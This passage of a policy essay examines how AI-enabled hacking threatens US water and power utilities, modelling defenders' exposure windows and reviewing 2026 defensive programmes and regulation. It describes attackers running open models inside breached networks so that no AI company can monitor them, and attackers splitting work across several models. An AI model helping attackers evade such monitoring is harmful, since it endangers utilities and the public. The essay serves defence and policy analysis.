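The claim that defenders prepare only for attacks they expect is the weakest of the four. A utility might take its PLCs off the internet because an insurer demands it, which would also protect it from attackers nobody had thought of. A utility might also expect an attack and still not prepare for it.

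### The Five Eyes warning

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies (United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), they said they expected frontier models to exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

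The agencies did not name a hostile state or an AI model in their warning. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took the warning to mean that advanced hacking models would be publicly available within months, which goes further than their statement. The article also noted that the agencies cited no secret sources. Representative Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, said in response that China was "just months, if not now weeks" from matching American frontier models. The tests since then support an estimate of months rather than weeks.

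The agencies said their advice was not new. They urged organisations to disconnect whatever didn't need outside access, install updates faster, deal with unsupported equipment, tighten logins and rehearse for a breach. They also warned that slow patching was especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles.

Five weeks later, intruders reached PLCs that water utilities still had connected to the open internet. Following the first item on the agencies' list would have kept them out. The statement was addressed to business leaders in general and didn't mention water plants, and it's unclear how many utility managers had read it. The intruders didn't need a frontier model, so the episode is little evidence for or against the AI forecast. It does suggest that a general warning is a poor way to get small utilities to act.

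Forecasts can also identify a danger correctly but misjudge how soon it will arrive. In May 2025, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* described a "realistic possibility" that critical systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences didn't keep up, but rated fully automated advanced attacks as unlikely in that period. The nearly autonomous attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026 suggests that the report underestimated the pace of automation.

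### Calculating exposure

Suppose the best US model gains some dangerous hacking ability in month 0. An adversary gets the same ability in month *L*, the lag, and attacks immediately. Defenders who foresee the threat start fixing their weaknesses in month *s*, and any who haven't started by the time of the attack start then. The work takes *P* months. The number of months for which the adversary can attack a utility that hasn't finished is:

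exposure = max(0, min(*s*, *L*) + *P* − *L*)

The term min(*s*, *L*) is the month in which the work starts, and adding *P* gives the month in which it ends.

If the defensive work takes three months and defenders start in month 1, they finish in month 4. An adversary with a five-month lag catches up in month 5, after the work is done, so the defenders are never exposed. If the adversary steals the model in month 0, the defenders have to start at once and are exposed for three months. Defenders who don't foresee the attack are exposed for three months in both cases.

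| Repair time | When defenders start | Exposure with a 5-month lag | Exposure after theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | month 1 | 0 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | when attacked | 3 months | 3 months |
| 18 months | month 1 | 14 months | 18 months |
| 18 months | when attacked | 18 months | 18 months |

When nobody foresees the attack, the lag cancels out (*L* + *P* − *L* = *P*), so model security postpones the exposure without shortening it. When repairs take 18 months, even defenders who start in month 1 are exposed for more than a year, and model security shortens their exposure by four months.

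If defenders start before the attack and don't finish in time, the exposure is *s* + *P* − *L*. An extra month of lag, a month's earlier start and a month off the repair time each shorten it by one month. Defenders can start before month 0 if somebody forecasts the ability before any model has it. If they began the 18-month job a year early (*s* = −12), they would be exposed for one month with a five-month lag, or six months if a theft removed the lag. Toner recommends both slowing the spread of dangerous abilities a little and getting better at forecasting them.

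### What the calculation leaves out

In practice nobody knows the lag in advance. In Commey's model, giving selected defenders a model early provides a real head start only if they deploy their protection before the adversary gets a substitute and before the public release. Commey draws these times from exponential distributions, which allow for both very short and very long waits. If defenders start at once and no public release is planned, the chance that they finish first is:

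average lag ÷ (average lag + average repair time)

With an average lag of five months, the chance of finishing repairs in time is 5/8, or about 63 per cent, for three-month repairs and 5/23, or about 22 per cent, for 18-month repairs. A utility with three-month repairs would therefore have more than a one-in-three chance of being late, even though it looks safe if the lag is assumed to be a fixed five months.

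The calculation also assumes that defenders notice an attack immediately. They would notice a dry water tower but might miss a hidden foothold. If intruders go unnoticed for *d* months, an unprepared utility's exposure is *d* + *P*. Volt Typhoon kept some of its access for at least five years, so with a three-month repair, exposure would last at least 63 months.

The number of months also doesn't measure how bad the harm would be. A month in which attackers can lock operators out of a pump is much less serious than a month in which they can destroy transformers. Because new abilities keep arriving, a utility that needs 18 months for each repair may never catch up. Taking a PLC off the internet avoids some of this problem because it protects against many future abilities at once.

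Restricting models can also slow repairs, because defenders use the same models to find and fix flaws. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that price or another state's export decision could cut a country's defenders off from models like those its attackers use. The US order of 12 June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models for everyone, and they were still off when the Five Eyes agencies urged organisations to use AI for defence.

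Defenders who have access to a model may still not use it. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) argues that even leading organisations, which have strong reasons to adopt AI for defence, may not do so in time if left to the market. Small utilities have less money and fewer specialists, so they will probably be slower.

### Theft of unreleased models

Theft is most dangerous when it gives attackers a better model than defenders have. Suppose a product has 100 flaws. An older model finds 50 of them, a newer one finds 90, and the defenders fix every flaw they find. The table shows how many flaws the attackers could still use if the two sides find flaws independently.

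| | Attackers have the older model | Attackers have the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders have the older model | 25 | 45 |
| Defenders have the newer model | 5 | 9 |

Stealing the newer model gives attackers 80 per cent more usable flaws, whichever model the defenders have, so model security matters even when defenders are well prepared. But giving defenders the newer model removes 80 per cent of the usable flaws, even after a theft. In reality, similar models may find many of the same flaws, which would help defenders who have the same model as the attackers.

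Better models for both sides don't help defenders at every stage. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains that at low levels of effort, defenders are unlikely to have found the same flaw as an attacker, but at high levels they might find every flaw. In its example, if both sides improved from finding 10 per cent of 100 flaws to finding 50 per cent, the number of usable flaws would rise from 9 to 25. It would fall back to 9 only when both found 90 per cent. Even then, the fixes protect only utilities that install them.

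An unreleased model is the worst kind to have stolen, because outside defenders can't use it and may not know what it can do. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they found the cryptographic weaknesses they announced in December 2026. A thief with one of those models might have found the weaknesses before any utility knew about them. Anticipation could not have replaced model security in that case, because nobody outside the companies had reason to expect the attack.

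The Cipher Brief argued that the government should learn what AI companies' internal models can do, including models they never plan to release. Officials might otherwise find out only after an adversary had stolen one and used it.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese hackers are looking for this kind of material. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the security company CrowdStrike linked Chinese hackers to more than 58 per cent of state-sponsored targeted attacks on technology companies. *Chinese Hackers Are Running AI Inside Stolen Networks* (Morris) reports that Google found one China-linked group had targeted proprietary AI research in North America. Neither report mentions the theft of a frontier model's weights.

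### The value of delay without preparation

Delaying an adversary can be worthwhile even if nobody prepares. The exposure formula assumes that an adversary attacks as soon as it can, but China has held access to American networks for years without causing a known outage. If China is waiting for a crisis, a utility is in danger only when the crisis comes after China gains the ability to attack and before the utility finishes its repairs.

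The table shows the chance that a crisis begins in the next two years while the utility is exposed, assuming a 1 per cent chance of one beginning each month.

| The utility's preparation | 5-month lag | Theft in month 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 21% |
| Starts an 18-month repair in month 1 | 13% | 17% |
| Starts a 3-month repair in month 1 | 0% | 4% |

Without any preparation, a five-month lag reduces the danger by about four percentage points, because the utility is at risk for five fewer months. Starting an 18-month repair in month 1 reduces the danger by the same amount. A three-month repair reduces it by about 17 points, with or without the lag. Anticipation is therefore much more valuable than model security when the repair is quick, but not when it is slow.

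### Attacks run on private models

AI companies that monitor their users can sometimes warn of attacks. Anthropic discovered the Chinese hacking campaign it disclosed in November 2025 because the hackers were using Claude. Just Security expects hackers to turn to open models with little or no oversight as those models improve. Morris reports that some hackers have already installed open models on cloud networks they had broken into, so no AI company could see what they asked the models.

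Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that attacks using Chinese AI are harder to trace and stop than those using Anthropic's or OpenAI's models, because the Chinese companies don't report criminal use of their products. Lee cites a Bloomberg report on the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5, which saw Chinese state-affiliated groups launch more than twice as many attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other open models to scout targets and write malware. Lee thinks this matters more than the autonomous attack on Taiwan's government, because it changes who can see the attacker.

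Reporting by Chinese companies would help only with the services they run themselves. If hackers use a downloaded copy of a Chinese model, investigators have to rely on what they find on the victim's systems or the hackers' own servers. In the Taiwan case, Dream had the operation's files but still could not determine which model the hackers had used, according to Lee.

When hackers use models from several companies, each company may see only part of their activity. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Hunt's researchers uncovered the campaign combining Claude Code with DeepSeek when they found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held exploit scripts and the operators' logs. The campaign's earlier reconnaissance stages included the United States. Anthropic could have seen the requests sent to Claude, but not those sent to DeepSeek.

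A private model removes the chance that an AI company will warn defenders before an attack reaches them, but it does less to hide the attack from the victim. Whichever model the attackers use, their commands have to cross the utility's network, where the staff or their software might notice them.

Investigators can also identify attackers without an AI company's records, though it may take years. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind QScan, a scanning platform, and QTRouter, a relay network. According to Lee, a contractor group had built both, and it worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the military. Each of QScan's scanners reported to central domains, which the authorities could seize. The group had been operating since May 2018.

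AI may also make these older methods of attribution less reliable. Lawfare described an espionage operation called SilkParasite, in which hackers use AI to support stealthy work and change their servers, encryption material and file names between deployments. Investigators who rely on such details to connect attacks would find fewer matches. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, said the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack used new AI capabilities or conventional methods. Officials could therefore investigate an attack and still miss evidence that China had a much better private model than anyone had assumed.

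An AI company that finds hackers among its customers can block their accounts immediately, which limits the harm but may lead them to switch to a model that nobody monitors. It can also watch them for longer to try to learn who the targets are, at some risk to those targets. In 2025, Anthropic banned accounts while it was still tracing a hacking operation.

### Early warning

To prepare in time, defenders need to know what new models can do. Tests of Chinese models are of limited help with this, because hackers can start using an open-weight model the day it comes out. CAISI took a week to publish its first results on Kimi K3, and AISI published its results on Kimi K3.1 Pro about a month after Moonshot released the weights. Such tests are most useful for estimating how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, which helps defenders predict roughly when the abilities of the newest American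 models will spread.

AISI's December report on GPT-6 Astra gives utilities an early warning. If an open-weight model matches Astra's result between January and April 2027, as past lags suggest, a utility that first heard of the ability in December would have one to four months to prepare. Testing models earlier, or before release, would give it more time. Utilities also need results from tests on industrial equipment, but nobody has published any for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

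Outside researchers can provide warnings too, if they have access to the best models. In Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, one security researcher said he used frontier models to track how abilities such as finding software flaws were developing. He worried that restrictions on American models would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate what was coming.

Public tests can't cover models that China keeps private. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios it was "quite possible" that China had some very good ones, but he cited no intelligence. American agencies could look for indirect signs, such as a sudden rise in the number of zero-days that Chinese groups use or in the number of networks they attack at once. Neither would be proof, since hiring more people could have the same effect.

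Sensors inside utilities could warn of attacks whichever AI model the attackers use. Ferren and colleagues want the government to deploy them on the systems that control physical infrastructure. A typical sensor copies the traffic on a control network, identifies which computers normally send commands to each PLC, and raises an alarm when a different computer does. This could greatly reduce the time intruders stay hidden. The sensors would work less well against CyberAv3ngers, the Iran-linked group that made its connections look ordinary by using the same software as plant engineers.

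Warnings also have to reach other utilities quickly. Ferren and colleagues propose that Washington require major technology providers to share threat information, and that it set up a national system for sharing it in real time. The Cipher Brief proposes a similar centre where AI companies could exchange reports of attempts to steal their models.

If the first water utility attacked in July 2026 had immediately shared which make of PLC the intruders reached and how, utilities in other states could have checked their own equipment that day.

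## What utilities and government can do with the time

A lead of four to seven months gives most utilities enough time to take their controllers off the internet, change default passwords and practise running the plant by hand. Few could patch or replace all their old industrial equipment that quickly. How much the lead helps therefore depends on which jobs utilities do first and whether small ones can find help.

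CSIS's July 2026 report, *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, allowed for a longer lead. It cited assessments that China either already had models with abilities like Mythos's or would have them in slightly less than a year. Later tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro point to the shorter lead.

### How long repairs take

There seems to be no national figure for how long flaws in industrial equipment stay unpatched, but maintenance schedules give some idea. An American nuclear plant typically refuels every 18 to 24 months, and a refinery may run for three to five years between major shutdowns. Staff often save updates for those dates because they can't safely stop the equipment at other times. A water plant has no such shutdown because the town needs water every day. Its staff have to wait until demand is low and update one pump or filter at a time.

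Even the mandatory standards for important sites on the high-voltage grid allow for delay. A company has 35 days to assess a new security patch, then another 35 to install it or write a plan for reducing the risk without it. Under such a plan, the flaw can remain for much longer. Microsoft reported in 2022 that 75 per cent of the most common industrial controllers on its customers' networks had serious unpatched flaws.

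Some products will never get a patch because the supplier has closed or no longer supports them, so the utility has to buy new equipment. *Securing the Future of Water* (2025), by the Water Sector Cybersecurity Task Force, lists the obstacles: old OT doesn't work with modern security methods, upgrades take a lot of money and planning, and other duties, such as meeting regulations, compete for attention. Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research centre, says companies also put off spending on resilience because its value is hard to measure until they need it.

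The number of utilities is itself a problem. In *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (CyberScoop, 2026), Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky count about 450 large water systems, 4,500 medium-sized ones and 45,000 that serve 3,300 people or fewer. They write that about 80 per cent of all systems lack basic cyber hygiene, a figure that comes from a senator's press release and depends on what counts as basic.

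If a specialist needs two days at each of the 45,000 small systems to find exposed equipment, disconnect it and set up safer remote access, the work would take 90,000 working days. Finishing in five months would take about 860 full-time specialists, not counting travel. The actual workload is smaller because some tiny systems have little automation to attack. But the specialists would have to know both water equipment and computers, and few people understand both.

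### Measures that don't need a patch

Taking a PLC off the internet is usually the quickest improvement. Staff first have to find it, which may mean searching the utility's phone bills for forgotten cellular modems. They may also have a good reason for the connection. For example, one operator might look after several small towns and check their pumps from home at night.

The utility can keep that arrangement by putting the PLC behind a gateway that requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. It can also limit a contractor's access to the hours of a job. Many PLCs have a physical key switch. With the key in the "run" position, they keep working but block changes to their program.

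Separating the control network from the office network takes longer. Engineers set the firewall to block every connection except those on a short approved list. They first have to watch the traffic, perhaps for weeks, to learn which connections the plant needs, because blocking the wrong one could stop a pump. A large plant might need most of a five-month lead to do this.

Simple physical devices can limit the harm if an attacker gets through anyway. Virginia Wright told the House science committee that a Russian group had compromised control systems at water utilities in three Texas towns in January 2024. Storage tanks overflowed, and the utilities lost tens of thousands of gallons. A float switch wired directly to a pump's motor will stop the pump when the water reaches a set level, whatever commands the PLC sends. The switch costs little and has no software to patch.

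Manual operation requires enough people. Take a town with 12 remote pumping stations, each of which needs a visit every four hours. If a visit takes 80 minutes including the drive, one crew can cover three stations, so the town needs four crews on every shift. It could probably manage that for a weekend but not for a month. Its neighbours might have no staff to lend if attackers had hit them too.

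Spare parts help utilities recover faster. A utility that keeps a spare PLC and a checked, offline copy of its program can replace a damaged controller within hours. Without them, it has to wait for a delivery and perhaps rewrite the program. The copy must be offline because intruders may have altered the one on the engineers' computer. Power companies also share spare transformers through industry schemes, though moving one that weighs hundreds of tons can still take weeks.

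Rehearsals show whether these measures work. In a good rehearsal, staff turn off the operators' screens, run part of the plant by hand, restore a PLC from a backup, and time each step. They may discover that the backup is three years old, or that only one person knows how to load it. A utility can rehearse several times during the US lead.

These measures work well against the exposed-PLC attacks of July 2026. They would do less against intruders who have working passwords and enter through the approved gateway. Float switches and spare parts would still help, because they don't depend on keeping intruders out.

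### The bottleneck between finding and fixing

Defenders already use AI to find large numbers of software flaws. Project Glasswing is a coalition through which Anthropic gives selected organisations its restricted Mythos models. *The AI Cyber Fix Washington Can't Afford To Botch* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, reports that the coalition found more than 10,000 serious flaws in its first month. In July, The CyberWire reported that Microsoft had fixed a record 570 flaws in its monthly update.

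Fixing flaws takes longer because somebody has to confirm that each flaw is real, tell the software's maker, write a repair and check that it doesn't break anything else. Anthropic acknowledges that disclosure, verification and patching are now the bottleneck for Glasswing, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure*. AI can also draft repairs, but CSIS cites a warning from some experts that AI-written code introduces new flaws more than 10 per cent of the time. A bad repair can do more harm on a PLC than on an office computer because it could stop the water supply.

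For industrial equipment, installing a fix is often the slowest step, and AI hardly speeds it up. Suppose a plant has to wait for its next shutdown, on day 300, to install a fix. Without AI, the equipment maker needs 30 days to find a flaw, 30 to write the fix and 60 to test it, so it publishes the fix on day 120 and the plant installs it 180 days later. If AI cuts the first two steps to a day each, the maker publishes on day 62, but the plant still installs the fix on day 300.

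The plant may even be in more danger than before. Attackers can compare the old and new versions of the software to work out what the maker repaired, and AI speeds that up. In the example, they have 238 days to use what they learn instead of 180. The maker's faster work still gives the plant an earlier warning, so it can block the route to the flaw while it waits to install the fix. Plants that can install the fix at once also benefit.

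Utilities can use AI for jobs that don't involve patches. A model can find forgotten openings in a firewall's rules, match an equipment list against known flaws, or draft a recovery plan for an engineer to correct. One national laboratory used Claude to speed up defensive testing on a simulated water plant. Anthropic described the work as a model for partnerships with government. Staff have to be careful about letting an agent scan a live control network, because unexpected traffic can crash some older PLCs.

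CSIS is fairly cautious about how much of this works outside the laboratory. It found credible prototypes and early deployments, but the strongest results were still "in controlled or pilot settings".

### The programmes of 2026

AI companies, volunteers and the government all announced help for utilities in the second half of 2026.

| Programme | What it offers | Who it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Water Watch Center | free monitoring and advice | water utilities serving under 10,000 people, in 26 states so far |
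| Project Watershed 250 | free assessments and hands-on repairs | participating water utilities in Texas |
| Anthropic's infrastructure programme | Claude models and engineers, with security firms | a small first group of providers |
| OpenAI's infrastructure initiative | subsidised access to models | water, power, local government and other critical services |
| Gold Eagle | a federal clearing house for software flaws | government, industry and infrastructure operators |

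The Water Watch Center is the most advanced effort to protect small utilities. SiliconANGLE's *DEF CON hackers launch Water Watch Center to defend small water utilities* (2026) reported that a group of volunteer hackers and the National Rural Water Association launched the centre on 7 August. The centre pays security companies, initially five, to monitor utilities' networks, and the companies share what they learn about attackers through the centre. Cybersecurity Dive reported that more than 90 per cent of the country's community water systems are eligible.

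By late November the centre was helping utilities in 26 states (Geller, 2026, *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*). The number of states doesn't show how many utilities the centre protects. Monitoring software usually runs on ordinary computers, so it could miss an intruder who reaches a PLC through its own modem.

The White House launched Project Watershed 250 in San Antonio on 31 August. Route Fifty's *White House launches water cybersecurity pilot in Texas* (2026) reported that officials were developing it before the summer attacks. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* named a dozen contributing companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Dragos. The companies will test the utilities' defences and help fix the weaknesses they find.

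Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, but Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* gave no figure for how many will take part. Most accounts describe a six-month pilot, which would end in late February 2027, although Cybersecurity Dive put it at 60 days. There were apparently no published results by early December. If the government waits the full six months before expanding the programme, utilities in other states might not get help until after an open-weight model has matched GPT-6 Astra.

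Anthropic's programme, announced on 8 October, relies on partners that already know industrial systems, such as Dragos, Nozomi Networks, Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* that the company had offered models and technical support to more than half the states and to large operators. The article does not give the number that accepted. Anthropic conceded that infrastructure is hard to defend "in many ways that AI cannot fix", and said its first group of providers would help it learn what works.

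StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* described a separate offer of up to $15 million in Claude credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with up to $100,000 each for smaller ones. The full $15 million would cover 150 governments at $100,000 each. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its own subsidised access at a September summit of 300 security leaders.

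The American Public Power Association, which represents local electricity utilities, started a programme to assess members' office and industrial systems. The Department of Energy pays for it, according to S&P Global.

A week before OpenAI's summit, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter about AI-enabled attacks, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. They warned that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The letter asks organisations to treat cyber defence as urgently as an ongoing incident, and recommends other protections where a patch would interrupt an essential service. It asks governments for money and AI companies for models, training and "significant funding", but sets no amounts or deadlines.

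Signatories also sell much of what the letter recommends. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026), they include security vendors, banks and insurers. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funded the CSIS report, which also favours AI-based defence. These interests don't make the advice wrong, and the letter includes plain measures such as tighter access controls. But free credits run out, and a utility that has built its monitoring around them will then have to pay. A town with little money should probably buy float switches and a spare PLC first.

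### Binding standards or voluntary help

In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried to make water utilities improve their cybersecurity by issuing a memo that interpreted existing regulations as covering it. The water industry objected, several Republican-led states went to court, and the EPA withdrew the memo. According to a CyberScoop article on water security, the agency still lacks clear authority to impose broad requirements. It can require risk assessments and emergency plans, but even those powers don't cover many small systems.

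Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, wants to start with one state and expand what works. He said that people "roll their eyes" at 50-state solutions from Washington, and he also rejected simply giving utilities money. The Pentagon's experience with defence contractors lends some support to his caution. In July it suspended part of its binding security standard for them because of the burden on small firms, The CyberWire reported.

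Ferren and colleagues want mandatory minimum standards for critical sectors, with real enforcement, and want technology vendors to be liable for insecure products. Vendor liability could help small utilities a great deal, because a water plant can't repair a badly designed PLC, but it would mostly affect new equipment. CSIS wants Congress to require that flaws be identified and patched, "or at least" to provide incentives, and to pay for the work in poorer sectors.

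Kramer, Butler and Teplinsky think current efforts don't address the underlying causes. They propose stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, with federal support for both. They describe a Senate bill, the Water Safety Shield Act, that would set tiered standards and provide $600 million a year. Split evenly among 50,000 water systems, that would be $12,000 each, enough for a gateway and some spare parts but not for a security employee.

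The main weakness of voluntary programmes is that they reach only the utilities that volunteer. A manager who doesn't know that a pump has a modem has no reason to apply for help. A mandatory rule would cover every utility but wouldn't give them the staff to comply, and a new law could easily take longer than the US lead in AI lasts.

A short rule, perhaps banning only default passwords and PLCs that anyone on the internet can reach, would avoid some of these difficulties. Officials could check for reachable PLCs over the internet, without visiting the plants, and send help to those that failed. A small team could phone the operators of all the 100-odd exposed systems in CISA's July count.

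### Cuts to CISA

CISA would be the natural agency to make those calls, but its staff fell from roughly 3,400 at the start of 2025 to 2,400 by the end of the year. Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the nominee to run the agency had waited more than a year for the Senate to act.

The wider system has weakened too. CSC 2.0 (2025), which tracks the recommendations of a congressional commission on cybersecurity, found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully carried out no longer counted as fully carried out. Congress twice allowed the law that protects companies when they share information about attacks to lapse within five months, according to CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026). The administration also abolished an advisory council that had given government and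 industry a legally safe way to confer. A CyberScoop opinion article argues that this discouraged companies from sharing information.

On 14 July the administration announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse set up in response to the large number of software flaws that AI is finding. The Treasury runs it with support from the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security and CISA, and it was already operating at launch, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. It is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans and to tell defenders which flaws to fix first.

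That could save small utilities a lot of effort, if someone turns the results into instructions they can follow. FDD points out that Gold Eagle depends on companies voluntarily sharing what they find, and wants Congress to protect those companies from lawsuits. It also warns that a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for hackers, and Volt Typhoon's record suggests that China would be interested in it.

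CISA can order federal agencies to repair dangerous flaws quickly, but it can only advise everyone else. Its remaining staff therefore have to persuade thousands of utilities, which takes more people than issuing an order. Ferren and colleagues treat restoring federal capacity as a condition for all their other proposals. They are probably right about anything that requires contact with small utilities, though the Water Watch Center shows that an outside group can do part of the work.

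### Early access or wide release

Anthropic says in *Expanding Project Glasswing* that it restricts its strongest hacking models because neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer has safeguards strong enough for general release. In the meantime, it is adding infrastructure providers and maintainers of important open-source software to the project. In August, it also put Mythos 5 into its Claude Security product and started a $35 million fund for open-source security, according to *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

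The restriction leaves out many legitimate defenders. SecurityBrief US reported Anthropic's estimate that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers may eventually need such tools. The *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, from executives and technical leaders in the United States and allied countries, asked the government to lift its June export controls on Anthropic's models and assess AI risks openly.

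For industrial equipment, giving a few companies early access to strong models could achieve most of the benefit. A town's water department can't rewrite the software inside a PLC, however good its model is, so fixes have to come from the manufacturer. A handful of manufacturers supply most of the market, and if they get a strong model several months early, they can have fixes ready before attackers catch up. Utilities also need help with their own settings and networks, but cheaper models can do much of that work, and the August letter recommends such models for broad coverage.

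The government has a conflict of interest, because American intelligence agencies have sometimes kept software flaws secret for their own use. CSIS recommends that they keep secret none of the flaws found when officials test new American models, because China could reasonably find the same ones within months. It argues that "a several-month lead should be devoted to correcting vulnerabilities."

### Whether AI favours attack or defence

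CSET's *Anticipating AI’s Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders, because their goals vary too much. *America Can’t Afford to Hollow Out Its Cyber Defenses*, a blog post by the security company AISLE, cites Bruce Schneier, Google's Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron as warning that AI strengthens adversaries far faster than it equips defenders. CSIS thinks AI could transform American defences, but only with quick and coordinated action.

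The speed of repair explains some of the disagreement. If people find flaws at a steady rate, then on average:

open flaws = flaws found per month × months needed to fix each one

In this example, with invented numbers, AI makes discovery five times faster for both a web browser and a family of PLCs.

| | Found per month | Months to fix | Open flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, before AI | 100 | 0.5 | 50 |
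| Browser, with AI | 500 | 0.1 | 50 |
| PLCs, before AI | 5 | 18 | 90 |
| PLCs, with AI | 25 | 18 | 450 |

Because browser updates install automatically, the browser's maker can keep up by cutting its repair time from two weeks to three days. To keep the PLCs at 90 open flaws, utilities would have to cut their repair time from 18 months to 3.6 months, which few could do. AI may therefore favour defenders of modern software and attackers of old industrial equipment.

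The formula probably overstates the long-run danger, since discovery should slow down once AI has found most of the flaws in an old product. It also counts flaws that attackers can't reach. If a utility takes its PLCs off the internet and allows only a few connections to them, most of the 450 flaws are useless to an attacker outside the network.

Intruders who are already inside a utility's network can still reach its systems. At a utility where Volt Typhoon may have working passwords, AI might be most useful for searching years of login records for an employee who seems to have signed in from two places at once.
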